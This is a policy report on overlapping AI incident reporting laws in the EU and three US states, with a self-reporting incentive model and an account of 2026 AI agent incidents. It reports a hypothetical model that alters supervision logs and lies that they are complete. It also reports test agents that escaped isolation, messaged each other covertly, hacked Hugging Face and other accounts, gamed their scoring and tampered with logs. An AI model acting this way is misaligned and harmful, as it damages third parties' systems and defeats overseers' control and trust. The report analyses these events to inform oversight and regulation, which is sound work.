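# Overlapping AI incident reporting laws and whether they help or hinder learning from failures

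## What must be reported, by whom and to whom

AI incident reporting means telling an authority or the public about events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Until recently, reporting was mostly voluntary for companies. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain failures to government. The laws differ in which events companies must report, how quickly and to which office. One failure can fall under several of these laws, as well as older laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product safety. Mandates overlap when they require reports of the same event, or parts of it, to different authorities.

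Supporters of the new laws expect them to reveal more failures. Many worry that companies facing several authorities will report late, disclose little and word their reports with lawsuits in mind. The AI laws are too new to show whether either group is right, so much of the evidence has to come from fields with longer records of incident reporting, such as aviation, hospital care and data breach notification.

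### What an incident report is for

An incident report can serve as a warning. If a model has found a way round the controls its developer relies on, an authority that hears of it within hours may be able to limit the damage. California's legislature wrote in the findings of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, that timely reports keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

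A report also gives the authority a record it can use to hold the company accountable. And it can help people who had no part in the event learn from it, such as a rival developer whose model has the same weakness. A warning has to be fast, even if it contains errors, but a lesson depends on an explanation of causes, which may take weeks to work out. A company will write that explanation more freely if it does not expect it to be used against the company in court.

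A simple count of reports therefore reveals little about whether a reporting law works. Four outcomes need separate attention:

- Detection: somebody notices that the failure happened.
- Reporting: the company tells the authority.
- Informativeness: the report explains what failed and why, in enough detail for an outsider to use.
- Changed practice: someone other than the reporting company then does something differently, for instance by fixing a product or adding a test.

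A reporting law can succeed in one respect and fail in another. For example, a short deadline may produce prompt reports that contain very little information.

A failure that nobody notices creates no duty to report, so reporting laws affect detection only indirectly. Companies do miss some failures. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents (cited in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). These incidents include ordinary technical faults, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often developers overlook harm.

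### Near misses, voluntary reports and public databases

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an AI system drafts a prescription for ten times the right dose and a pharmacist catches it. Near misses can expose the same weaknesses as accidents without anyone getting hurt. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

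Mandatory reporting is a legal duty, usually backed by a penalty. Voluntary reporting leaves the choice to the company or individual. In confidential reporting, the receiver knows who the reporter is but protects their identity, often with limits on punishment. The American state laws mainly impose duties but also allow some voluntary reporting. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving models smaller than those the laws cover, and all three states let members of the public file reports. California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), whose web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and the public can submit them confidentially. This confidentiality keeps a report out of public view but does not protect the developer from a fine.

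Public databases work without the cooperation of companies. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, runs a leaderboard to encourage them, and covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. The AIAAIC Repository, which also takes public submissions, includes events that could have caused harm. The AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) scans reputable news media and counts only events that led to harm. All three depend heavily on what becomes public, so a failure inside a laboratory that no journalist or user hears about will not appear in them. Mandatory reporting to government could fill this gap.

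Because the databases define an incident differently, their totals are hard to compare. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several classification schemes can coexist, since sorting incidents by technical cause and sorting them by type of harm help with different questions. They are more concerned about conflicting legal definitions, because a definition determines what a company is legally required to do. They also note that it is unclear whether a fault that recurs across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many. Their evidence is a comparison of texts, which establishes that the definitions differ but not how many real events are missed as a result.

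### The European and Californian definitions

A reporting threshold is the set of conditions an event must meet before the law requires a report. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the threshold is a "serious incident". As Sidhu and colleagues quote it, this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

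- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights"
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Incidents qualify only if they have caused harm, so near misses do not have to be reported. Serious injury to one person is enough.

AGORA's text of California's SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury; harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk"; and loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth, which does not require harm, is when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring,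 outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, a fault that harms a few people in each of a thousand deployments may never meet this definition.

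A hypothetical incident shows how much the two definitions differ. Suppose a developer sells a frontier model in Europe and California and also uses it to maintain its own software. Engineers tell the model to close a connection to outside networks. One night, it alters the logs they use to supervise it so that it can keep the connection open, then reports that the logs are complete. An engineer notices the next morning and cuts the connection, and no one is harmed.

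In California the developer probably has to report this, because the model deceived its developer outside any test, and an unsupervised connection to outside networks could well count as a materially increased risk of a catastrophic cyberattack. It is not a serious incident under the EU definition, because none of the listed harms followed. If the model were instead part of a recruitment product and marked down applicants from one ethnic group, that would breach European discrimination law and could be a serious incident. It would not be reportable in California, since nobody died or was injured and the model did not deceive its developer.

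The word "probably" is unavoidable in the first case because the developer itself decides, at least at first, whether the added risk was material. A cautious lawyer and a cautious engineer might decide differently. The question became a practical one with the AI agent incidents of 2026.

California's threshold was once lower. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill narrowed some incident categories to events that actually result in harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, is reportable in California only once it has led to death or injury, even though the thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Europe's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act, is stricter on this point. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of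 weights, within five days, according to a comparison of the laws by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Readers will find other versions of these definitions. SB 53 has a second one in its whistleblower provisions, under which theft of weights also counts if it leads to loss of property. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* includes loss of property in the definition that governs developers' reports, but the statute does not. Some accounts of New York's law still describe an earlier text, which tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or to $1 billion in damage.

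### The duties in December 2026

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced that earlier text with California's definition. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, changed the European dates the same month.

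| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (in general, above 10²⁵ operations in training) | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations in training) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California |
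| Who receives | National market surveillance authority; for some systems, the European Commission's AI Office | AI Office | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Threshold | Serious incident | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
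| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Under the Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California |
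| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | As for Article 73 | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Maximum penalty | Member states set penalties; where the AI Office supervises, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | As in New York |
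| Date of effect | 2 August 2026 on paper; in practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Source followed | Sidhu and colleagues; European Union | METR | AGORA; METR | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly; Levi and colleagues |

As of early December 2026, only Article 55 and SB 53 impose reporting duties that are in effect. The Code's deadlines bind only its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

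Under the state laws, any frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones, with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined for failing to do so. None of the three laws puts a duty on businesses that only use a frontier model, although a hospital or a bank may be the first to see it fail.

### Whether Article 73 already applies

Article 73 is the broadest of the five duties because it covers AI in ordinary uses such as recruitment and medical devices. In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act to postpone three sections of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in a different part of the Act. If Article 73 is read on its own, it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026.

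The duty falls on providers of high-risk AI systems, however, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. They start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products. Until then, no system legally counts as high-risk, so no report is required. No provision says this explicitly, and a national authority could try to argue that Article 73 already covers systems that plainly will be high-risk. That argument looks weak because the Act offers no other test of what high-risk means. The amendment also calls for separate rules for machinery that mirror Article 73, and lawmakers set the deadline for those rules at 2 August 2028 to match the start of the high-risk rules, which further weakens the argument.

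Even after those dates, reports may arrive slowly, because the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the deadline, later units of the same design are exempt too. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

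### What the reports contain and who reads them

The state laws require very little information in a report. The reporting form in AGORA's text of SB 53 has four elements: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York and Illinois copied the list. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to.

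The Code of Practice calls for much more, including, according to METR, a root cause analysis, the chain of events, any patterns found in monitoring after release, and the corrective measures taken or recommended. Signatories send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. On paper, the European system provides for an early warning followed by an analysis of the causes, while the American one may require only the warning.

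A 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase, summarised by Sidhu and colleagues, would standardise a few components of incident reports: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the surrounding context. A developer could meet the state requirements while leaving out most of these. Sidhu and colleagues regard the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap and offer their own template.

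The laws also differ on when the reporting period starts. California counts 15 days from "discovering" an incident, which gives a company some room to investigate before concluding that it has discovered one. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This should lead to earlier reports, some of which will turn out to be mistaken.

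Confidentiality protects developers from the public more than from the Attorney General, who in each state is the only official able to sue for penalties over unreported incidents. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives every report directly. In New York, the receiving office must consider passing reports on to the Attorney General, and in California it may share them with state agencies. A developer's lawyer will therefore review a draft report knowing that the Attorney General may read it.

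Other developers, who might learn the most, receive nothing directly. All three states require a yearly anonymous, aggregated summary of incidents for the governor and legislators, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, 1 January 2028 in New York and 1 January 2029 in Illinois. Because there are few frontier developers and the threshold is high, a summary may have to leave out the technical lesson to keep the company anonymous.

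### One event, several authorities

Each state law's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, though each law also allows a developer to follow an equivalent federal rule instead. If a large developer's model seriously injured people in Europe and the United States in or after January 2027, in an event that met both definitions, the developer would have to report to New York's Department of Financial Services and two Illinois offices within 72 hours, and to Cal OES within 15 days. The AI Office would expect a first report within 15 days, or within 10 if someone died, and updates after that. If the danger continued, the developer would also have to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The same event could also trigger notices under data protection law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, cybersecurity law such as its NIS2 Directive, and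 product safety rules for medical devices, vehicles or consumer goods.

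## Why more reporting duties might help, and why they might backfire

Some hope that extra duties will reveal more failures, while others worry that they will produce late, guarded reports. A third view is that the number of duties matters less than how authorities treat companies that report and what they do with the reports. Most authors accept part of each view, so several have argued for more than one.

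### The case for several duties

Every reporting threshold excludes some failures, and a law with a different threshold can cover them. Once the Californian and EU laws are both fully in force, a developer bound by both would probably have to report the altered logs under one law and the biased recruitment tool under the other.

Different people also notice different failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which reviews reporting in nine American industries, cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that someone else had already filed.

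In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and only 10% told a public agency. A business that sells a service built on someone else's AI model may therefore hear of a failure long before the developer or the regulator does.

This evidence supports having more people report, which is different from having more authorities to report to. Pilots and air traffic controllers each saw a different part of the same collision, but a developer that sends the same facts to four offices doesn't add another view of the incident.

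*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, makes a detailed case for combining reporting channels. It proposes that the law require companies to report certain incidents, that companies and professionals be able to report others voluntarily, and that the public, journalists and watchdogs have their own channel. A voluntary scheme misses companies that have no reason to come forward, and a mandatory one covers only incidents that meet the legal definition.

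Their most striking evidence comes from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary scheme collected 176 from the state over a similar period. Part of the gap is probably because the voluntary scheme covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. New York also used its reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or body part. These events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but a drop that small could easily be chance.

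Several reports of one event also let authorities check one account against another. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used California's mandatory collision reports for driverless cars as a benchmark for the AI Incident Database, which relies on news coverage. The database held 75 driverless car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with an average reporting delay of 170 days. The database alone could not show whether a rise in incidents was due to more dangerous cars, more driving or more press attention.

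Supporters can also argue that having several reporting duties makes failures harder to conceal. If two authorities share information, a company that has told one about a failure gains little by hiding it from the other.

### The case against

The engineers who can explain a failure often also have to supply facts for the reports. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report should contain when someone attacks an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human instruction. The list includes the agent's memory, its level of autonomy, the tools it used and the sequence of steps that led to the incident. EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but an attack that builds up slowly may go unnoticed for longer, and some of this evidence may be gone by then.

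Reporting forms also collect different information. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's draft template for high-risk systems includes serial or batch numbers and software versions, whereas the OECD's framework covers how much autonomy the system had and whether several systems interacted. The Commission also asks for an incident's "end date" without specifying whether that is the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A company could honestly give two authorities different dates, and a plaintiff's lawyer could present the difference as a contradiction.

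This risk encourages defensive reporting, in which companies disclose only what the law requires, in words chosen to limit legal exposure. When several offices may see a report, a careful lawyer will write it for the one most likely to punish the company, so the office that wanted a technical explanation gets the same guarded text. Some companies also keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. This problem is related to lawyers' control of data breach investigations.

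Vague rules make evasion easier. When American rules were unclear about which safety defect documents car manufacturers had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed and gave regulators confusing answers. One later recalled vehicles for a problem it had said was not a safety issue. But these manufacturers dealt with a single regulator, so overlapping duties cannot explain their behaviour.

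*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested, raised the problem of overlap three months before California passed SB 53. It supports incident reporting but calls for consolidation to avoid "reporting fatigue due to multiple fragmented processes", in which people write or read reports less carefully because there are too many. It also warns that broad criteria can bury important reports among trivial ones. The report does not measure fatigue in AI reporting, so its warning about fatigue rests on experience in other fields.

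Dixon and Frase also worry about fragmentation, even though they want more reporting channels. More than half of American states based their hospital reporting rules on one list of serious events, but many changed the list, which made national totals hard to compile. For AI, Dixon and Frase want one central body to set minimum requirements that other agencies can adapt. Their second paper, *AI Incidents* (2025), develops the content of those requirements. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it argues for mandatory reporting of near misses and of all incidents, whatever their severity. This would capture small failures that add up to a large one, but it would also greatly increase the number of reports to write and read.

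### The case for better design

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fines discourage the openness that learning requires. They suggest that governments may need one system that companies can use without fear of punishment and another that leads to audits and penalties. On this view, two systems can work better than one, as long as each has a clear purpose.

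People may also trust an agency more if it has no regulatory powers and so cannot punish them for what they report. The best-known example is the American aviation scheme run by NASA, which offers pilots and others limited immunity. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports, though people do not always act on such intentions.

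Protection alone may not be enough. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation scheme, including having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect similar difficulties with AI developers, who compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

Low turnout in healthcare also counts against relying on voluntary reporting. Dixon and Frase found only 103 providers registered with a national voluntary programme, in a country with 6,129 hospitals. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (Robusto, 2025), a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a national hub for AI incident reports that would also be voluntary.

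Bommasani and colleagues therefore propose combining mandatory reporting by developers with voluntary reporting by users. They recommend starting with a short, tightly defined list of harms and widening it as authorities learn from the reports. They also note that companies sometimes ignore reporting duties, as happened with adverse reactions to vaccines. In their view, reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce, or where the law offers some protection in return.

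Other proposals concern what happens after a report arrives. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of events such as oil spills and railway accidents and passes them to the right agencies, so callers don't have to work out which agency to contact. Dixon and Frase want an independent agency to investigate the causes of major AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. They also suggest that AI systems carry something like a flight recorder, so investigators depend less on what a company chooses to report.

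### An illustrative model of the decision to report

Under the rule in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), people report their own violations if the sanction for reporting is no greater than the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. The following model adapts this rule to several authorities. Its numbers are invented, and it only illustrates how the arguments fit together.

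A company reports to authority *i* when

*cᵢ* + *eᵢ* < *pᵢ* × *Fᵢ*

Here *c* is the cost of preparing the report, and *e* is the added legal exposure, meaning the average cost of the fines and lawsuits that the report makes more likely. *p* is the chance that the authority learns of an unreported failure, and *F* is the penalty the company then pays.

Suppose each report costs a company $20,000 to prepare and adds $60,000 of legal exposure. Each authority has a 5% chance of discovering the failure by itself, and the penalty for not reporting is $1 million. The expected penalty is $50,000, less than the $80,000 total cost of a report, so the company stays silent. Suppose also that the engineers who understand the failure have 300 hours to work on it before the reports are due, and that each report takes 50 of those hours.

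If the authorities do not share information, the company makes the same calculation for each and reports to none. If they share everything, the company escapes only if none of them notices the failure. With *n* authorities that each have an independent 5% chance of noticing, the chance of being caught is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Sharing also stops the company from reporting to only some of them, because the others would hear of the failure anyway and impose the penalty.

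| Authorities | Information sharing | Chance that each authority learns of an unreported failure | Expected penalty per authority | Reports filed | Hours left for root-cause analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not applicable | 5% | $50,000 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | No | 5% | $50,000 | 0 | 300 |
| 2 | Yes | 9.75% | $97,500 | 2 | 200 |
| 4 | No | 5% | $50,000 | 0 | 300 |
| 4 | Yes | 18.5% | $185,000 | 4 | 100 |

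With these numbers, adding a second authority makes the company report only if the two authorities share information. Adding two more leads to no further disclosure, because the first two already know about the incident, and leaves 100 fewer hours for analysis. A company that doesn't report keeps all 300 hours for analysis, but nobody outside the company learns from its work.

The result changes if the failure is harder to hide. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is $100,000 even without sharing, so the company reports to every authority it must. Extra duties then only add work, reducing the hours left from 250 with one authority to 200 with two and 100 with four.

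Sharing can also backfire. Suppose companies learn that a report to a technical agency will reach a prosecutor, which raises the legal exposure from each report to $180,000. Reporting then costs $200,000 per authority, more than the $185,000 expected penalty for not reporting when four authorities share information, so the company stops reporting again. Sharing also helps less if the authorities depend on the same sources. If all four would learn of the failure only from the same newspaper story, the chance of discovery stays at 5%.

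Better design can achieve the same disclosure with less effort. If legal protection cut the exposure from $60,000 to $20,000, reporting would cost $40,000, and the company would report to a single authority with no sharing, leaving 250 hours for analysis. Harmonisation, which means aligning definitions, deadlines, forms or channels so that one report can serve several duties, also saves time. If four authorities accepted a common form that took 50 hours to complete and 10 to adapt for each additional authority, the company would keep 220 hours instead of 100.

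The model leaves out a lot. Companies may report because they care about safety or their reputation, and they rarely know the chance of being caught. The model also counts every report as equally useful, although a company can meet its duty with a few vague sentences.

### The economics of self-reporting

Kaplow and Shavell explained why a government would offer lighter treatment to people who report themselves. Suppose a company that breaks a rule has a 10% chance of being caught and would then pay $1 million. Its expected penalty is $100,000. If the government charges companies that come forward $100,000, or slightly less, they have reason to report, and breaking the rule costs them about as much as before. The government saves money because it no longer has to investigate the companies that reported themselves.

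The discount must be larger when the chance of being caught is small. If that chance is 5%, the charge for a company that reports should be no more than $50,000, a reduction of $950,000. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts are often modest even when offenders have a good chance of escaping, so offenders have little reason to come forward. They also noted that some companies underestimate the risk of being caught or do not realise that they have broken a rule.

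Overlapping mandates make it harder to set the right discount on fines for companies that report incidents. An authority can lower its own fine, but it usually cannot stop another authority or a private claimant from using the facts in a report. A company may therefore decide not to report, even when one authority offers a large discount, because it still fears penalties or claims from others.

Handling reports also costs money. In the model, self-reporting saves resources only if examinations are expensive and frequent enough to outweigh the cost of processing reports and collecting payments. If an examination costs $50,000 and the authority examines 10% of companies, each self-report saves an average of $5,000 in examination costs. The scheme then pays for itself only if handling a case costs less than about $5,600. An authority that would never have examined the company saves nothing but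 still has to process its report.

A company may also admit to something less serious than what happened. When Kaplow and Shavell allowed for several kinds of violation, they found that authorities should examine those who report nothing most often, those who report minor violations less often, and those who report grave ones least often. Otherwise offenders would gain by understating what they did. An AI regulator that looks closely only at the most alarming reports would give companies a reason to play down their failures.

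The theory explains whether a company will admit to a violation and how much enforcement costs. In the model, a company reports truthfully if it tells the authority what kind of violation it committed. It does not need to explain the cause, so the theory offers little guidance on how to obtain reports that others can learn from.

### Deliberate ignorance

The American state deadlines depend on what a developer has discovered or reasonably believes, so a developer that rarely checks its systems will have fewer incidents to report.

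Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified a related problem in criminal law. Holding a company liable for its employees' crimes gives it a reason to monitor them more closely. But monitoring also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the crimes that still occur and punish the company for them. If this effect is strong enough, heavier liability can reduce monitoring.

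Extra reporting duties could have the same effect. In the model, the easily discovered failure costs the company $80,000 to report to each authority. If finding it early would save $200,000 in later damage, a company with one authority to report to would gain $120,000 by finding it, not counting the cost of looking. With two authorities, the gain would fall to $40,000. With four, the company would lose $120,000, so it would do better not to look unless the law punishes ignorance. If it did learn of the failure, it would still report to all four, so the problem would not show up in the reporting figures.

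Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, considered how the law could avoid this. They distinguished measures that make wrongdoing harder from those that make it more likely to come to light. For an AI developer, limiting what a model can access would make wrongdoing harder, while reviewing its logs would make it more likely to come to light. A company that pays the same penalty however it behaves after a failure has good reason to limit access but may have little reason to review the logs.

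Complete immunity for companies that monitor and report may lead them to do too much of the risky activity, because they do not bear the full cost of the harm they cause. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states gave companies' environmental audits some form of legal privilege, which limited the use of the audits as evidence against them. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that these privileges did not give companies the right incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

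They preferred high penalties with a substantial reduction for companies that do all three. Even a company that met every duty would still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the chance of detection. If it caused $2 million of harm and one in four such cases were detected, it would pay $8 million, and a company that had neglected its duties would pay more. Their analysis focuses on deliberate wrongdoing by employees, though they say it also applies, with some changes, to unintentional wrongs. Most AI failures are unintentional, so the analysis fits them imperfectly.

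Deliberate ignorance probably has limits in AI, because developers need to monitor their products to keep customers, and users or journalists may discover a failure first. It is most dangerous for internal failures that outsiders never see. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies must be equipped to monitor for the events they have to report, which suggests pairing a duty to report with a duty to monitor.

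### What each view predicts

The three views differ most on whether companies would detect failures and how informative their reports would be. Under all three, a new mandate could increase the number of reports, so an increase would not show which view is right. A fall in internal monitoring after a new duty took effect would support the critics. If companies wrote fuller reports to an agency that cannot punish them than to one that can, that would support those who emphasise design.

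| Outcome | If several duties help | If several duties backfire | If design matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | More failures come to light, because more people look for them and each law covers different events | Companies monitor less, especially for failures that outsiders cannot see | Detection improves where the law requires monitoring or rewards companies for finding failures |
| Reporting | Companies report more, because hiding a failure from every authority is harder | Companies report obvious failures to everyone, often late, and stay silent about hidden ones | Reporting rises where protection is strong and silence is risky, whatever the number of authorities |
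| Informativeness | Authorities learn more by comparing accounts | Reports become shorter and more guarded, and companies send the same text to every office | Reports explain more when the receiver cannot punish the company and the form asks about causes |
| Changed practice | Lessons reach more regulators and the companies they oversee | Few lessons spread, because engineers lack time to analyse failures and officials lack time to read reports | Practice changes where someone investigates the causes and passes the findings on |

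## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems or acted on public websites without permission. Only one formal report is publicly known to have been made under Article 55 of the EU AI Act or California's SB 53, the two reporting duties then in effect. Outsiders learned of the other incidents from the developers' publications, the press and independent researchers.

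### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had entered its systems. At the time, the company did not know which model was behind the attack, according to a chronology by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

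On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack and had deliberately left out safeguards that it applies to its products. OpenAI intended the models to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to find answers to the test. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it later said it had never planned to release.

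OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), dates the first signs of trouble to two months before the intrusion. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a message for other agents in a shared software store, and agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began using the store to exchange messages. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

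In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the affected service without realising what the agents had been using it for, and testing resumed. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public the next day.

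Some OpenAI staff had seen the problem about six weeks before the intrusion, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant it was. A duty to report near misses might have helped, because somebody would have had to decide how serious the May events were. But it might have changed nothing, because the people who would have signed the report had not heard the full story from their colleagues.

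OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. At the time, it was monitoring many of its training runs this way, but not these evaluations. The estimate may be somewhat generous, because OpenAI refined its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what the models had done.

### What the published accounts explained

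OpenAI's public account was far more informative than the brief reports that the American state laws require. It described four patterns behind the incident: the models cheated to earn rewards, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise a broken task and stop safely, an idea that other developers could copy without access to OpenAI's systems.

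OpenAI also let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend a total of six days at its offices, according to beSpacific's reprint of their report (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had developed a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked for several days to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs along the way.

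The review also found that about 700 agents directly attacked Hugging Face, not the one or two that earlier accounts had suggested, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

The reviewers focused on 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as relevant. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about that week, but much less so about May and June, when the earlier warnings appeared. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also noted matters that OpenAI had still not disclosed.

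OpenAI revised its initial description of the incident as it learned more. On 28 July, it added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are not a sign of failure as long as the company dates them and does not change its claims silently. Dated corrections let readers see what the company knew at each stage.

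No known law obliged OpenAI to publish any of this. In the same month, it had voluntarily disclosed another misaligned internal model, which it took offline while it built new safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised the candour of that disclosure and noted that OpenAI had kept it off its main social media account for fear it would look like self-promotion. Companies can evidently have reasons unrelated to regulators for limiting what they publicise.

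### Incidents that OpenAI did not report

OpenAI notified the European Commission's AI Office of the Hugging Face intrusion, but not of two other events involving its agents. In one, the agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, in May, they targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language.

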